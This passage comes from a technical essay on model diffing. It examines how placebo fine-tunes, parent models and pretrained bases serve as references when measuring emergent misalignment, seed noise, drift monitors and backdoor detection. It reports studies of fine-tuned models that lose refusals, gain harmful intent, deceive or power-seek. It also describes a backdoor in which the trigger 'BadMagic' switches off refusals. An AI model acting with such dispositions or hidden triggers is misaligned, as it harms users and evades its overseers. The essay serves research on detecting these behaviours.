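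In this simple model, the correct answer (0, 6) lies between the two results, and reporting both would be informative. The choice also depends on the question. Matching the number of steps is right for someone who wants to know everything that changed because the answers were bad, including any extra generic drift they caused. Someone looking for the direction of the disposition itself would treat that extra drift as contamination.

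The training method limits how closely a placebo's drift can be matched to the test model's. Nghiem and colleagues found that drift along their trait directions built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps of full fine-tuning. With LoRA, a researcher can save checkpoints during training and choose a pair with equal drift. With full fine-tuning and a checkpoint every ten steps, drift has already levelled off by the first checkpoint, so training a weaker placebo for longer may never bring its drift up to the test model's. Raising the placebo's learning rate might, but then the two models' training recipes would no longer match.

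Ignoring training length is worse than either kind of matching. When Nghiem and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a benign instruction-following dataset, an alarm based only on drift along the main axis wrongly flagged about 69% of checkpoints. They eliminated most of these false alarms by also giving the alarm the step number and the drift per step. A long benign run can evidently drift as far as a short misaligned one, so a placebo trained for much longer than the test model would subtract too much.

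### Seed noise

Two runs on identical data end with different weights if their random seeds differ. The seed usually sets the order of the examples and, with LoRA, the starting value of A in the correction BA. Since B starts at zero, A receives no gradient at the first step and only B changes. The first update to each weight matrix can therefore respond only to the r input directions set by A's random starting value.

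Suppose a measurement such as a projection has variance s² between seeds. A researcher trains k test models and k placebos with independent seeds and subtracts the averages. Each average has variance s²/k, so

variance of the difference = s²/k + s²/k = 2s²/k

With one run each of the test model and the placebo, the standard error is 1.41s. With three runs of each it is 0.82s, and reaching 0.5s takes eight. The placebo removes a bias, but using one doubles the variance compared with a parent diff on the same number of test models, because the parent is a fixed model with no seed noise.

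Using the same seeds in both arms can reduce that noise. If paired runs have correlation ρ, the variance becomes 2s²(1 − ρ)/k. But ρ may not be large, because different completions can make paired runs diverge soon after they start. It is unclear whether Domingues and colleagues paired their seeds. Their setup section describes the inducer and its control as sharing a seed, but an appendix lists the adapter seed among the differences.

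Adding evaluation prompts does not reduce seed noise. Domingues and colleagues scored 3,202 items but trained each model once per dataset, and they acknowledge that their confidence intervals leave out variation between training runs. The intervals show how precisely they measured these models, so the score from another run on the same data could fall outside them.

Three seeds are better, but intervals based on them can be too narrow. Nghiem and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the three runs, which with so few runs returns the lowest and highest values. The dangerous Llama models scored 24.3%, 22.9% and 19.4% on the misalignment test, and the reported 95% interval is 19.4% to 24.3%. A standard t-interval for the same scores runs from about 16% to 28%. The safe versions all scored 0%, so the wider interval doesn't change the conclusion, but it could if the effect were smaller.

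Noise does extra damage to lengths and cosines, because it adds up over thousands of dimensions. If D is the true difference and s² is now the variance summed over all dimensions, then

average squared length of the measured difference = ‖D‖² + 2s²/k

If the true difference has length 2 and the total seed noise s is 3, one run of each model gives a measured difference with a typical length of 4.7 and a cosine of only about 0.43 with the true one. With three runs of each, the cosine rises to about 0.63, and with ten to about 0.83. Seed noise would give the measured difference a nonzero length even if the true difference were zero. A researcher can find the right baseline for that length by training two placebos with different seeds and subtracting one from the other. If the difference between test and placebo is not longer than the difference between the two placebos, its length is not evidence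 that the misaligned content had an effect.

### Subtracting too much

A more serious objection to placebos is that a close one may contain part of the disposition. If the placebo acquired a fraction λ of the misaligned shift, then

test − placebo = (g + m) − (g + λm) = (1 − λ)m

λ may be larger when the placebo's data are more similar to the test model's. A null result could then mean either that fine-tuning produced no disposition or that it produced the same one in both models.

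When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned Ministral-3-14B on secure code as a control, its average misalignment shift was 0.275 on their normalised scale, while no other control exceeded 0.090. They treat the secure-code control as a possible confound, because fine-tuning on any code may explain part of the shift they measured after training on insecure code.

Whether such a shift belongs to the disposition is debatable. Some of the tests ask for content that a model should refuse to give, and earlier work found that even benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Suppose a placebo gave harmful answers half as often as the test model. If weaker refusals count as a generic effect of fine-tuning, subtracting the placebo would remove the right thing, but if they count as part of being misaligned, it would remove half the trait.

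It is harder to argue that the educational control is harmless. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment in models trained on it. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on it was significantly misaligned when prompts included cues from the training data, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. For this placebo, λ evidently depends on the input. It may be close to zero on neutral prompts, but on prompts with an educational cue it could be large enough to cancel much of what the researcher wants to see.

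λ can also be negative. The benign sports stories were not neutral, because GPT-4o wrote them to be safety-conscious. Training on them could move a model towards caution, and subtracting it would then exaggerate the misalignment. Something like this happened in the deception scores of Domingues and colleagues. The misaligned fine-tunes rose by 0.429 on the normalised scale and the controls fell by 0.114, which makes a gap of 0.543. About a fifth of that gap comes from the controls becoming more honest than their parents.

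Researchers can respond by training several placebos, since each one is likely to be wrong in a different way. With Betley and colleagues' two controls and an unrelated-chat placebo, the comparison splits into three parts:

test − chat = (secure − chat) + (educational − secure) + (test − educational)

The first bracket contains what the model learned from code of any kind, the second what it learned from writing vulnerable code when asked, and the third what it learned from giving that code to users who had not asked for it. Misalignment in the third bracket would be good evidence that the model learned something from the deception as well as the code. If the misalignment were mostly in the first bracket, the insecure code would explain little of it.

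Three placebos with three seeds each add nine runs to the three for the test model, which is practical for small adapters. The three brackets are not independent tests, because the educational runs count positively in the second and negatively in the third. An unlucky set of educational runs therefore makes one of those two brackets look too large and the other too small. Dubiński and colleagues' result is also a reason to measure all three brackets twice, on neutral prompts and on prompts with an educational cue, because the third could shrink considerably when the placebo is misaligned too.

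## What control fine-tunes have shown

The value of training a placebo depends on the size of the generic effect. If harmless training barely moves a model, the parent is a good enough reference. If it moves a model almost as far as misaligned training does, most of a diff against the parent is unrelated to misalignment. Only a few groups have trained controls and examined their internals. Their results range from no movement to nearly three-quarters of the misaligned model's movement.

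### How far harmless training moves a model

The best evidence comes from the extreme-sports pairs. Nghiem and colleagues trained each parent on reckless stories and, separately, on safety-conscious stories for the same prompts, with three seeds for each. They projected each model's change from its parent onto their seven trait directions, then divided by the length of the parent's average activation so the models could be compared. The drift is the length of the resulting seven-number vector.

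| Model | Drift, safe stories | Drift, dangerous stories | Safe as share of dangerous | Misaligned answers, safe | Misaligned answers, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 72% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.18 | 0.28 | 65% | 0.5% | 7.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.08 | 0.23 | about 36% | 0% | 26.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.39 | about 31% | 0% | 21.7% |

(The drifts are midpoints of the reported intervals, and the percentages for Mistral and Gemma follow from those midpoints.)

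Nghiem and colleagues quote the percentages for Llama and Qwen, which are the two highest. In the other two models, the safe stories caused only about a third as much drift as the dangerous ones, so the effect of harmless training varies a lot between models even with the same dataset and recipe. Seed noise can't explain the gaps, because Llama's safe runs drifted by 0.40 to 0.43 and its dangerous runs by 0.56 to 0.57.

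Llama drifted more in its safe runs than any of the other three models did in their dangerous runs. Someone with a Llama fine-tune of unknown purpose could reasonably take a drift of 0.41 as a sign of misalignment, yet the safe Llama fine-tunes gave no misaligned answers. The only misaligned answer in any safe run came from Qwen, one of roughly 216 answers (0.5%).

How much of the dangerous drift a placebo removes depends on the angle between the two shifts as well as their lengths. If Llama's dangerous drift has length 1 and its safe drift 0.72, subtraction leaves a length of

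√(1 + 0.72² − 2 × 0.72 × c)

where c is the cosine between them. That is 0.28 if the shifts point the same way, 0.47 at a cosine of 0.9, and 1.23 if they are perpendicular. Both kinds of story moved the models mostly along one shared axis, so the true value for Llama is probably towards the low end.

Some of the safe drift is specific to the training data. Both sets of completions are sports narratives, so these pairs cannot separate the domain effect of learning to tell sports stories from the effects of fine-tuning on anything at all. The safe stories also promote caution, which may have caused some drift of its own. The drift measure leaves out any change that the seven trait directions don't capture.

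### A control that did not move

By contrast, the average activation of Syed's secure-code control apparently did not move from the parent's at all. The way Syed calculated the effect size of 0.0 makes it more likely that the adapter failed to load.

Let v be the fine-tuned model's average activation minus the parent's, over Syed's 115 prompts. When both models' activations are projected onto the direction of v, the distance between the two averages is

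v · v / ‖v‖ = ‖v‖

and the effect size is ‖v‖ divided by the spread of the activations along that direction. Syed used the same prompts to extract the direction and to test it, so the effect size can never be negative, and even a meaningless shift gives a positive one. It is exactly zero only if v is zero. To round to 0.0 it must be below 0.05, which is less than a 1,900th of the 95.5 that Syed reports for insecure code.

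We would expect training to have a larger effect than that. Syed's recipe takes roughly 375 steps on about 6,000 examples in batches of 16, at a learning rate twenty times the one Domingues and colleagues use. Even a parent that already writes secure code well won't assign probability 1 to every token in the dataset, so the adapter still receives gradients and changes. As a rough guide, if secure code had produced 31% of the insecure model's shift, which was the smallest share in the sports experiment, the effect size would have been around 30.

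The accuracy figure is suspicious too. Two models and 115 prompts give 230 activations, so 50.0% means that the direction classified exactly 115 of them correctly. Identical models would produce this result, because each prompt's two activations would be the same and the direction would classify one correctly and the other incorrectly. A small but real shift would usually put a few pairs on opposite sides of the threshold and give a slightly higher score.

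None of this proves that the adapter failed to load. Comparing the secure-code model's answers with its parent's would be an easy check, but Syed reports no behavioural results for that model. Syed's recommendation that controls of this kind become standard is a good one, but one run on one model with 1.5 billion parameters is poor evidence that generic effects are negligible.

### Which way it moves

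In two of the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, the large generic effect pointed in a direction related to misalignment. If the direction were unrelated, the effect would matter less, because a researcher could project it away.

Across 48 fine-tunes, covering four datasets and three seeds in each model, a single axis explains 78.6% of the variation in final drift. The fine-tunes tended to move in one direction along this axis, which mostly means less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

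One of the four datasets was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with correct solutions. In Llama and Gemma, the shifts from GSM8K and from bad medical advice each had a cosine of about 0.98 with the main axis, so their cosine with each other must be at least about 0.92. The main difference was that the medical shift was longer, though unequal learning rates may explain part of that. A researcher who compared the maths model with its parent would therefore probably see a loss of harmlessness, although the model was trained only on maths problems.

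In Mistral and Qwen, the benign datasets caused smaller shifts that followed the axis less closely, so the direction was somewhat helpful for these two models.

One possible explanation is that the parent starts near the well-behaved end of every trait. The trait directions contrast a good assistant with a bad one just before the answer begins. Training that moves the model away from its usual way of preparing an answer could then look like a loss of good traits, whatever replaces them.

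The cosine of 0.98 also applies only to the seven trait coordinates, and maths and bad medicine may differ more than those coordinates suggest. For example, two shifts could have identical parts of length 1 within the trait space and parts of length 2 outside it that are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine would be 1 within the trait space but 0.2 overall. When Nghiem and colleagues repeated the analysis on the full activations, the main component explained between 37% and 78% of the variation, depending on the model, so in at least one model no single axis explains most of the variation.

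Even among models trained on the same data, the direction of drift is a poor guide to behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues trained adapters of different ranks on three datasets, with one seed each. The models gave misaligned answers 7% of the time on average at rank 4 and 23% at rank 16, yet the rank-4 and rank-16 drifts had a cosine of at least 0.95 for every model and dataset. The size of the drift is not enough to predict behaviour either. Two Llama fine-tunes that had moved equally far along the main axis gave misaligned answers 4.0% and 29.2% of the time.

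### Telling the two kinds of drift apart

The direction and size of a checkpoint's drift predicted misalignment better together than either did alone. Nghiem and colleagues built several monitors that use drift to predict how misaligned the model will be, and tested them on 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

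| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Length of the full activation difference | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| A single "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The last row shows that projecting a parent diff onto one misalignment direction can cause false alarms. That monitor caught nearly all dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Some of these false alarms may have been early warnings, since about 95 of the 251 safe checkpoints came from runs that later became misaligned.

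The seven-trait monitor was fitted to labelled fine-tunes of the same parent, including the maths runs. This gave it an advantage over a bare parent diff, because its training data included examples of harmless drift in that model. In effect, it uses control fine-tunes as training examples instead of subtracting them.

On the sports pairs, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones. A linear classifier flagged all 45 safe Mistral checkpoints, even though it ranked every dangerous checkpoint above every safe one. So the two kinds of drift did differ in Mistral, but a researcher without a placebo would not have known where to set the threshold.

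Longer benign runs were harder to classify correctly. On fine-tunes using 5,000 Alpaca examples, a logistic model with all seven traits and the step number flagged 95% of Llama's checkpoints as misaligned and none of Mistral's. A random forest with the same inputs flagged 1.7% of Llama's and 49% of Gemma's. After enough harmless training, a model's trait profile can resemble that of a misaligned model, and which models are flagged depends on the classifier.

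### Which parts of the network change

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examines a similar question about attention heads, the units in each layer that carry information between token positions. Its three test models were fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations.

For each head, the researchers copied its output from a test model into the parent. They measured how much closer this brought the parent's activations, at a later layer, to the test model's misalignment direction. Of the 368 heads ranked this way, three were in the top five for all three test models. If the rankings were random, the expected number would be about 0.001.

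They then restored the parent's outputs at each test model's top five heads. The share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Restoring random heads from the same layers gave 33.5%, 55.3% and 42.6%, respectively.

The top heads clearly contribute to the misalignment, but the overlap could still be a generic effect of fine-tuning. If every fine-tune of this parent changes the same three heads most, three misaligned fine-tunes will share them too. Measuring movement towards a misalignment direction doesn't rule this out, because fine-tuning on school maths moved Llama and Gemma along a similar axis.

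The researchers trained a control on good medical advice but report no head ranking for it. They restored the parent's outputs in the control at the five heads they had selected in the bad-medicine model, then checked whether the control's preferences changed. For each prompt, they subtracted the average log-probability per token of an aligned answer from that of a misaligned one. Across ten pairs of answers, this margin went from −0.151 to −0.147, so the control preferred the aligned answers about as much as before.

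That result is hard to interpret because the control had little misaligned preference to remove. Benign training could have changed those heads considerably without affecting this margin. In a separate pilot, the control gave no misaligned answers in 112 attempts, but its prompts differed from those given to the test models. Even if the attempts were independent, zero out of 112 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%.

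The researchers acknowledge that the control doesn't establish broad behavioural specificity. Ranking the benign model's heads would be a more direct test and require no further training. If the same three heads ranked highest, they would probably be the heads that fine-tuning changes most in this parent model, and the overlap would provide little evidence about misalignment.

### How the controls behave

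The largest set of controls comes from Domingues and colleagues, who fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen misaligned datasets and their benign counterparts. Their benchmark, EMERGE, scores eight kinds of bad behaviour on prompts outside the training domain. The table gives the average change in score from the parent model, where 1 is the largest possible increase in bad behaviour.

| Behaviour | Misaligned data | Benign data |
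|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | 0.042 | −0.021 |
| Overall | 0.233 | −0.023 |

Domingues and colleagues count 104 controls. Twelve of the thirteen datasets have a control on the same prompts, which gives 96 controls across the eight models. The other eight are the secure-code models, which serve as the control for insecure code. The averages support this reading. For the five behaviours with enough prompts to score on every dataset, the misaligned column matches the average over all thirteen datasets to three decimal places.

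Thirteen of the 104 controls provide very little evidence because they are fine-tunes of Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed on misaligned data either, with an average shift of 0.001. An unchanged control is informative only if the same training recipe can change the model. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their adapters had limited influence on this model because they modified the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

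In the other models, the gap between the two columns is good evidence that the misaligned answers, rather than ordinary fine-tuning on the same subjects, caused most of the change in behaviour. The controls were no more likely on average to produce dangerous or abusive content, even though earlier studies had found that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

But a control's internals can move away from the parent's even when its behavioural score stays near zero. The Llama models trained on safe sports stories gave no misaligned answers and still had 72% of the dangerous drift. EMERGE doesn't measure activations, so its controls could have drifted just as far. The −0.023 score is evidence that these datasets are harmless, but someone diffing activations can't use it to estimate how much of a parent diff they would cancel.

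### Code spillover

A control's usefulness also depends on which behaviour the researcher scores. Syed gave models 115 supposedly non-coding prompts and measured misalignment by "code spillover", the number of answers that contained code, code-like syntax or references to insecure programming patterns. Each of the four parent models scored 4. After training on insecure code, they scored between 43 (Gemma) and 76 (Qwen).

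Spillover is a poor proxy for misalignment. A model that answered a question about friendship with a harmless Python function would count as misaligned, while one that recommended violence in plain English would not. Training on 6,000 coding answers will probably make a small model write more code whether or not the code is secure, so much of the increase in spillover may come from training on code in general rather than on insecure code.

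Syed checked the scoring against 60 hand-labelled answers and found no errors. This shows that the scoring is good at finding code, but not that code is a sign of misalignment. Qwen's answers to the 15 "harmless QA" prompts contained spillover 7 times. Another 15 of the 115 prompts are in the "Coding" category, but they can't have called for much code, since the parents scored only 4 overall.

This also affects the steering results. Subtracting Syed's misalignment direction from the insecure-code Qwen cut its spillover from 70 answers to 32, while random directions of the same size had much less effect. The direction evidently influences spillover, but one that represented "write code" would have passed the same test. Syed then tried 12 prompts about subjects such as deception and power-seeking, and also scored those by spillover.

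A spillover count for the secure-code model would help with both problems. If the count stayed near 4, the adapter may never have been active. If it rose close to 76, the adapter was working, spillover is mostly a domain effect, and the 50.0% must be a measurement error.

### Placebos that change alignment

The one clear exception to the near-zero values in EMERGE's benign column is deception, which fell by 0.114. The parents had deceived on 40% to 70% of these prompts, so the drop is very roughly five percentage points. The other seven behaviours average −0.002, so deception accounts for most of the overall −0.023.

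The deception prompts pressure a model to deny something it knows to be true. The controls may have become more honest, or they may have become worse at going along with the pressure. The benchmark's two judge models also have trouble labeling deception. Their agreement with human labels was 0.44 and 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although each figure is based on only about 22 answers.

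The overall shifts also vary between individual controls, with a standard deviation of 0.063, so some became noticeably better behaved and others worse. The outlier is Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, with a shift of 0.275, which is larger than the average shift that misaligned data caused in six of the eight models. Dropping this run changes the overall control average only from −0.023 to −0.026, so the outlier can't be detected from the average alone.

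Ministral was the most susceptible of the eight models and lost the most capability on misaligned data, so the outlier may have occurred because any fine-tuning disturbs it easily. The effect could also come from training on code, as Domingues and colleagues suspect, or from one unlucky run. Ministral isn't the only case, since OpenAI's fine-tunes on benign human-written data also raised misalignment in some models.

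Fine-tuning on some datasets causes misalignment even though each example is harmless on its own. Domingues and colleagues cite three cases from other researchers: facts that together imply a persona, unpopular aesthetic preferences, and scatological answers. These datasets can be small. The scatological one has 200 examples, and one implying that the model is Hitler has 90. A proposed placebo may therefore be unsuitable even if a reader finds nothing objectionable in it, because the model may learn a pattern across the examples that the reader misses.

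Whether a dataset works as a placebo can also depend on the training method. Betley and colleagues created number sequences with negative associations, such as numbers linked to extremist groups, to induce misalignment. Training low-rank adapters on this dataset had so little effect that Nghiem and colleagues treated it as benign in all four of their models. After full fine-tuning on the same data, Llama gave misaligned answers 9.3% of the time, above their threshold for a dangerous model. Qwen and Gemma stayed at about 3% or below, and Mistral became too incoherent to score reliably.

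## One test model measured against three references

Suppose a team fine-tunes a chat model on bad medical advice and compares the result with each of the three references. The numbers in this example are invented. Each entry is the mean activation of one of the four models along one of four perpendicular axes, and each axis represents something that training might change. All activations are taken on the same prompts, at the same layer and positions, with the pretrained base set to zero.

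| Model | Chat format | Medical domain | Refusal | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent | 10 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Placebo (good medical advice) | 10 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Test model (bad medical advice) | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Instruction tuning gave the parent model its chat format and refusals, and moved it slightly away from harmful intent. Both medical fine-tunes then increased medical content by the same amount. Both also weakened refusal and raised harmful intent, but these effects were much larger in the fine-tune on bad advice.

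Subtracting each reference from the test model gives three differences:

| Comparison | Chat format | Medical domain | Refusal | Harmful intent | Length | Cosine with harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test minus base | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 10.7 | 0.19 |
| Test minus parent | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 5.2 | 0.58 |
| Test minus placebo | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.78 |

The cosine quadruples from the top row to the bottom row, while the projection on harmful intent stays between 2 and 3. The vectors differ mainly in their components other than harmful intent. Chat format makes up 88% of the squared length of test minus base, so steering with that vector would mostly push a model towards sounding like an assistant. In test minus parent, medicine, refusal and harmful intent each make up a third of the squared length.

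Refusal appears to rise by 1 when the test model is compared with the base, but to fall by 3 against the parent and by 2 against the placebo. A researcher with only the base could correctly report that the test model represents refusal more strongly than the base does, but would miss that it has lost three quarters of the refusal that instruction tuning gave its parent.

The placebo's drift from the parent is (0, 3, −1, 0.5). Its length is 3.2, or 62% of the test model's drift, which is close to the measured shares for Qwen and Llama on sports stories. The two drifts point in somewhat different directions, so the remainder after subtraction is also 3.2 long, and the lengths can't be used to split the change into 62% generic and 38% due to the bad advice. The placebo accounts for all of the medical shift, a third of the lost refusal and a sixth of the rise in harmful intent.

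Real drifts can have the same mismatch between length and content. Nghiem and colleagues built monitors from seven trait directions, and these predicted much less misalignment in the safe sports models than the drift lengths alone would suggest. In Llama, the safe drift was 72% as long as the dangerous one, but its predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%.

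The example's least realistic assumption is that the axes are perpendicular. In Nghiem and colleagues' models, the directions for good traits had cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 with the directions for bad ones. If refusal and harmful intent had a cosine of −0.3, a model whose only change was a loss of 3 units of refusal would also appear to gain 0.9 units of harmful intent.

### Four patterns

Each axis in the example shows a different pattern across the three references. The bracketed numbers are the shifts against the base, the parent and the placebo, in that order.

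| Where the shift appears | Example | Usual reading | A case where that reading is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base only | Chat format (10, 0, 0) | Instruction tuning caused it, and the fine-tune left it alone | The base read plain text while the other models read a chat template, so some of the shift is formatting |
| Base and parent | Medical domain (3, 3, 0) | Any fine-tune on this subject would cause it | The placebo acquired some of the misaligned trait, and subtracting it removed the evidence |
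| Parent and placebo, but hardly the base | Refusal (1, −3, −2) | The misaligned data undid instruction tuning, and the model returned towards its pretrained behaviour | The model has a value similar to the base's on this axis but has moved somewhere new on others |
| All three | Harmful intent (2, 3, 2.5) | The misaligned data added something that neither the base nor the parent had | Bad answers are shorter than good ones, and the axis partly measures length |

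A shift that appears only against the placebo usually means that the placebo moved and the test model didn't move by more than seed noise. This could easily happen with a placebo trained on unusually cautious answers.

A backdoor experiment shows how a placebo can change the interpretation of a parent diff. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to comply with harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic" and to refuse them otherwise. They took the difference in weights from the parent, which they call the base, extracted its main directions and turned these into ranked lists of words. Refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high, which looked like a detection of the backdoor. They then trained a control, or placebo, on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with a refusal for every harmful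 request. With LoRA, the refusal words ranked just as high for the control. With full fine-tuning, they ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model than for the control.

Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that the words show a change in refusal but don't show that a trigger switches refusal off. That seems right, but the match doesn't establish that the two models changed in the same way. The directions in their weight comparison have no sign, so the method decodes each one forwards and backwards. A control that learned to refuse more and a backdoored model that learned to refuse less could produce the same list of words. On the example's refusal axis, an unsigned method would report changes of 1, 3 and 2, and miss the reversal.

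The "base and parent" pattern can also result from a bad placebo. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from StackOverflow data. One dataset paired each question with its most upvoted answer, and the other paired it with its most downvoted answer. The downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Subtracting a model trained on the upvoted answers would therefore remove some of the misalignment, and a researcher who considered that model an ideal placebo because the questions match might wrongly attribute the missing part to chemistry.

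Answer length could realistically confound the "all three" pattern. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few aligned examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response lengths between the datasets. Once the researchers matched the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. A placebo whose answers are longer than the test model's would leave the same artefact in test minus placebo. The paper also found that internal drift oscillated during training whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, so the size of a shift at one checkpoint may be a poor measure of the trait.

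### Does a misaligned model return to its base?

No published study appears to have measured one misaligned test model against its pretrained base, its parent and a placebo fine-tune. The false-fact experiment in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used the base and the parent. Nghiem et al. and Petrowitsch et al. used the parent and a placebo.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) is the closest to a three-reference study of emergent misalignment. Giordani compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (the base), its instruct version (the parent) and a fine-tune of the instruct version on insecure code (the test model). The hypothesis is that training on insecure code erodes what instruction tuning added, so that older behaviour returns. This corresponds to the "parent and placebo, but hardly the base" pattern, except that the study had no placebo.

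For some of the evidence, Giordani measured the probability each model gave to a harmful answer in which an assistant wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base model and the insecure-code model gave it similar probabilities, and the parent model gave it a much lower one. After the words "I wish I could", the parent favoured continuations such as "help", while the other two spread their predictions more widely and included "control" and "erase".

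To compare the models' internals, Giordani defined an "alignment direction" at each layer as the parent's mean activation minus the base's. The activations came from the first 64 tokens of the answers in the insecure-code dataset. Giordani then projected all three models' activations onto this direction. The insecure-code model stayed close to its parent in the early layers and moved towards the base in the deeper layers.

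The invented example shows why this is weaker evidence of a return than it seems. Put the base at 0 and the parent at 1 on the line between them. A model's position on the line is then

(model − base) · (parent − base) / ‖parent − base‖²

The squared length of parent minus base is 10² + 4² + 1² = 117. The test model's position is 102/117, or 0.87, so it appears to have moved 13% of the way back to the base. The placebo's position is 112.5/117, or 0.96, so good medical advice alone accounts for 30% of the apparent return.

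Most of the test model's movement isn't along the line from the parent to the base. Its shift from the parent, (0, 3, −3, 3), has a cosine of only 0.27 with that direction, and its distance from the base barely changes, from 10.8 to 10.7. The model did drift towards the base, but "the model returned to its base" would be a poor description. Giordani's projection also misses movement in other directions, because it can only measure movement along the line that joins the two references.

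Another problem is that Giordani took the measurement on the same dataset used to train the insecure-code model. The parent may represent flawed code from an assistant as unusual, while the pretrained base may not, because its training data included plenty of bad code. Training on the dataset would make such code less unusual to the insecure-code model, and this alone could move its activations towards the base's. Running a secure-code fine-tune of the same parent on neutral prompts, alongside the other three models, would help separate this effect from lost alignment. It would also complete the set of references, and the secure-code data already exist.

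Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuning returns a model to its pretrained behaviour, by scoring pretrained and misaligned models on the same questions. If it does, the two should get similar scores overall and score low on the same questions. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the harmlessness scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from those of the pretrained model. On 1,414 everyday questions, three of the five models tested differed significantly. The average correlation with the pretrained scores was 0.30 on both sets, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation between questions.

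These results are evidence against a full return but not against a partial one, which would also leave the scores different. Even the correlation of 0.30 is hard to interpret, because some questions probably elicit harmful answers from any model. The correlations of the parent and a placebo with the base would be useful baselines.

### Which claim needs which reference

The claim "the training changed this" requires comparing the test model with its parent. If the builders trained in stages, the parent has to be the checkpoint from before the stage in question. This is the easiest of the claims to support, but it can be true of uninteresting changes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two diffing methods on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume implicitly that its user is female. Neither method found the assumption. They found other real differences that were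 side effects of fine-tuning, including that the parent gave more structured explanations with clearer transitions.

Showing that the misaligned content caused a change requires a control model fine-tuned on benign content. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a comparison with the parent alone can't distinguish a method that detects the backdoor from one that detects the effects of fine-tuning in general. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained a matching control on good advice from the same domain. They ranked sparse autoencoder features by how much their activation rose, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but measured the rise relative to the control instead of the parent.

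They then classified the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose, and features for refusal, crisis response and empathetic language fell. This fits the claim that the bad advice changed something related to alignment. But most of the 400 had no apparent connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of prompts and conversations or responded to particular tokens.

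Subtracting a same-domain placebo evidently doesn't isolate misalignment. The good and bad answers may also differ in style. For example, if bad advice happens to use a punctuation mark more often, the misaligned content may well have changed a feature that detects that mark. Vetter and colleagues also used one random seed throughout, so some features could have shifted by accident.

Subtracting a reference can't establish the claim "The model has this trait." The example sets the base at zero only by convention. If the base's real value on the harmful-intent axis were −5, the test model's would be −3, and all three differences would be the same.

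Nghiem and colleagues found a related problem when they fine-tuned models that were already misaligned. A monitor calibrated on fine-tunes of a clean parent missed the misalignment in these runs, and recalibrating it did not make it reliable again.

Claiming that a model has a trait requires examining the model itself, most simply by testing its behaviour. Domingues and colleagues criticize existing safety benchmarks for measuring how safe a model is at a single point, because the score mixes old misbehaviour with whatever the fine-tune added. That objection is fair when the question is what the fine-tune did. Someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs the absolute score, regardless of which stage of training caused the misbehaviour.

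Supporting a claim that instruction tuning caused something requires the parent-minus-base diff. The test model is needed only to show whether the effect survived the later fine-tune.

### Bad answers or a disposition to harm

The remainder after the placebo, (0, 0, −2, 2.5), looks like a disposition because one of the axes is called "harmful intent". In a real experiment, the researcher would have built that axis from examples of misaligned and aligned text, and a model could move along it for a less worrying reason. The test model, unlike the placebo, had to learn to produce thousands of wrong medical answers, so some of the remainder must come from whatever a model needs to produce them, such as a representation of which treatment is wrong. A harmless model that writes the incorrect options for medical exams would need this too.

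A second placebo could separate the two by training on the same bad answers, but with prompts that ask for mistakes medical students should learn to spot. If it ends up at (10, 3, 1.5, 1.5), subtracting it from the test model leaves (0, 0, −0.5, 0.5), so most of the earlier remainder came from learning the bad answers. If it ends up at (10, 3, 3, 0), the difference is (0, 0, −2, 2), so most of the earlier remainder depends on giving the answers to people who wanted good ones. As with educational insecure code, the result would need checking on prompts that resemble the placebo's training data.

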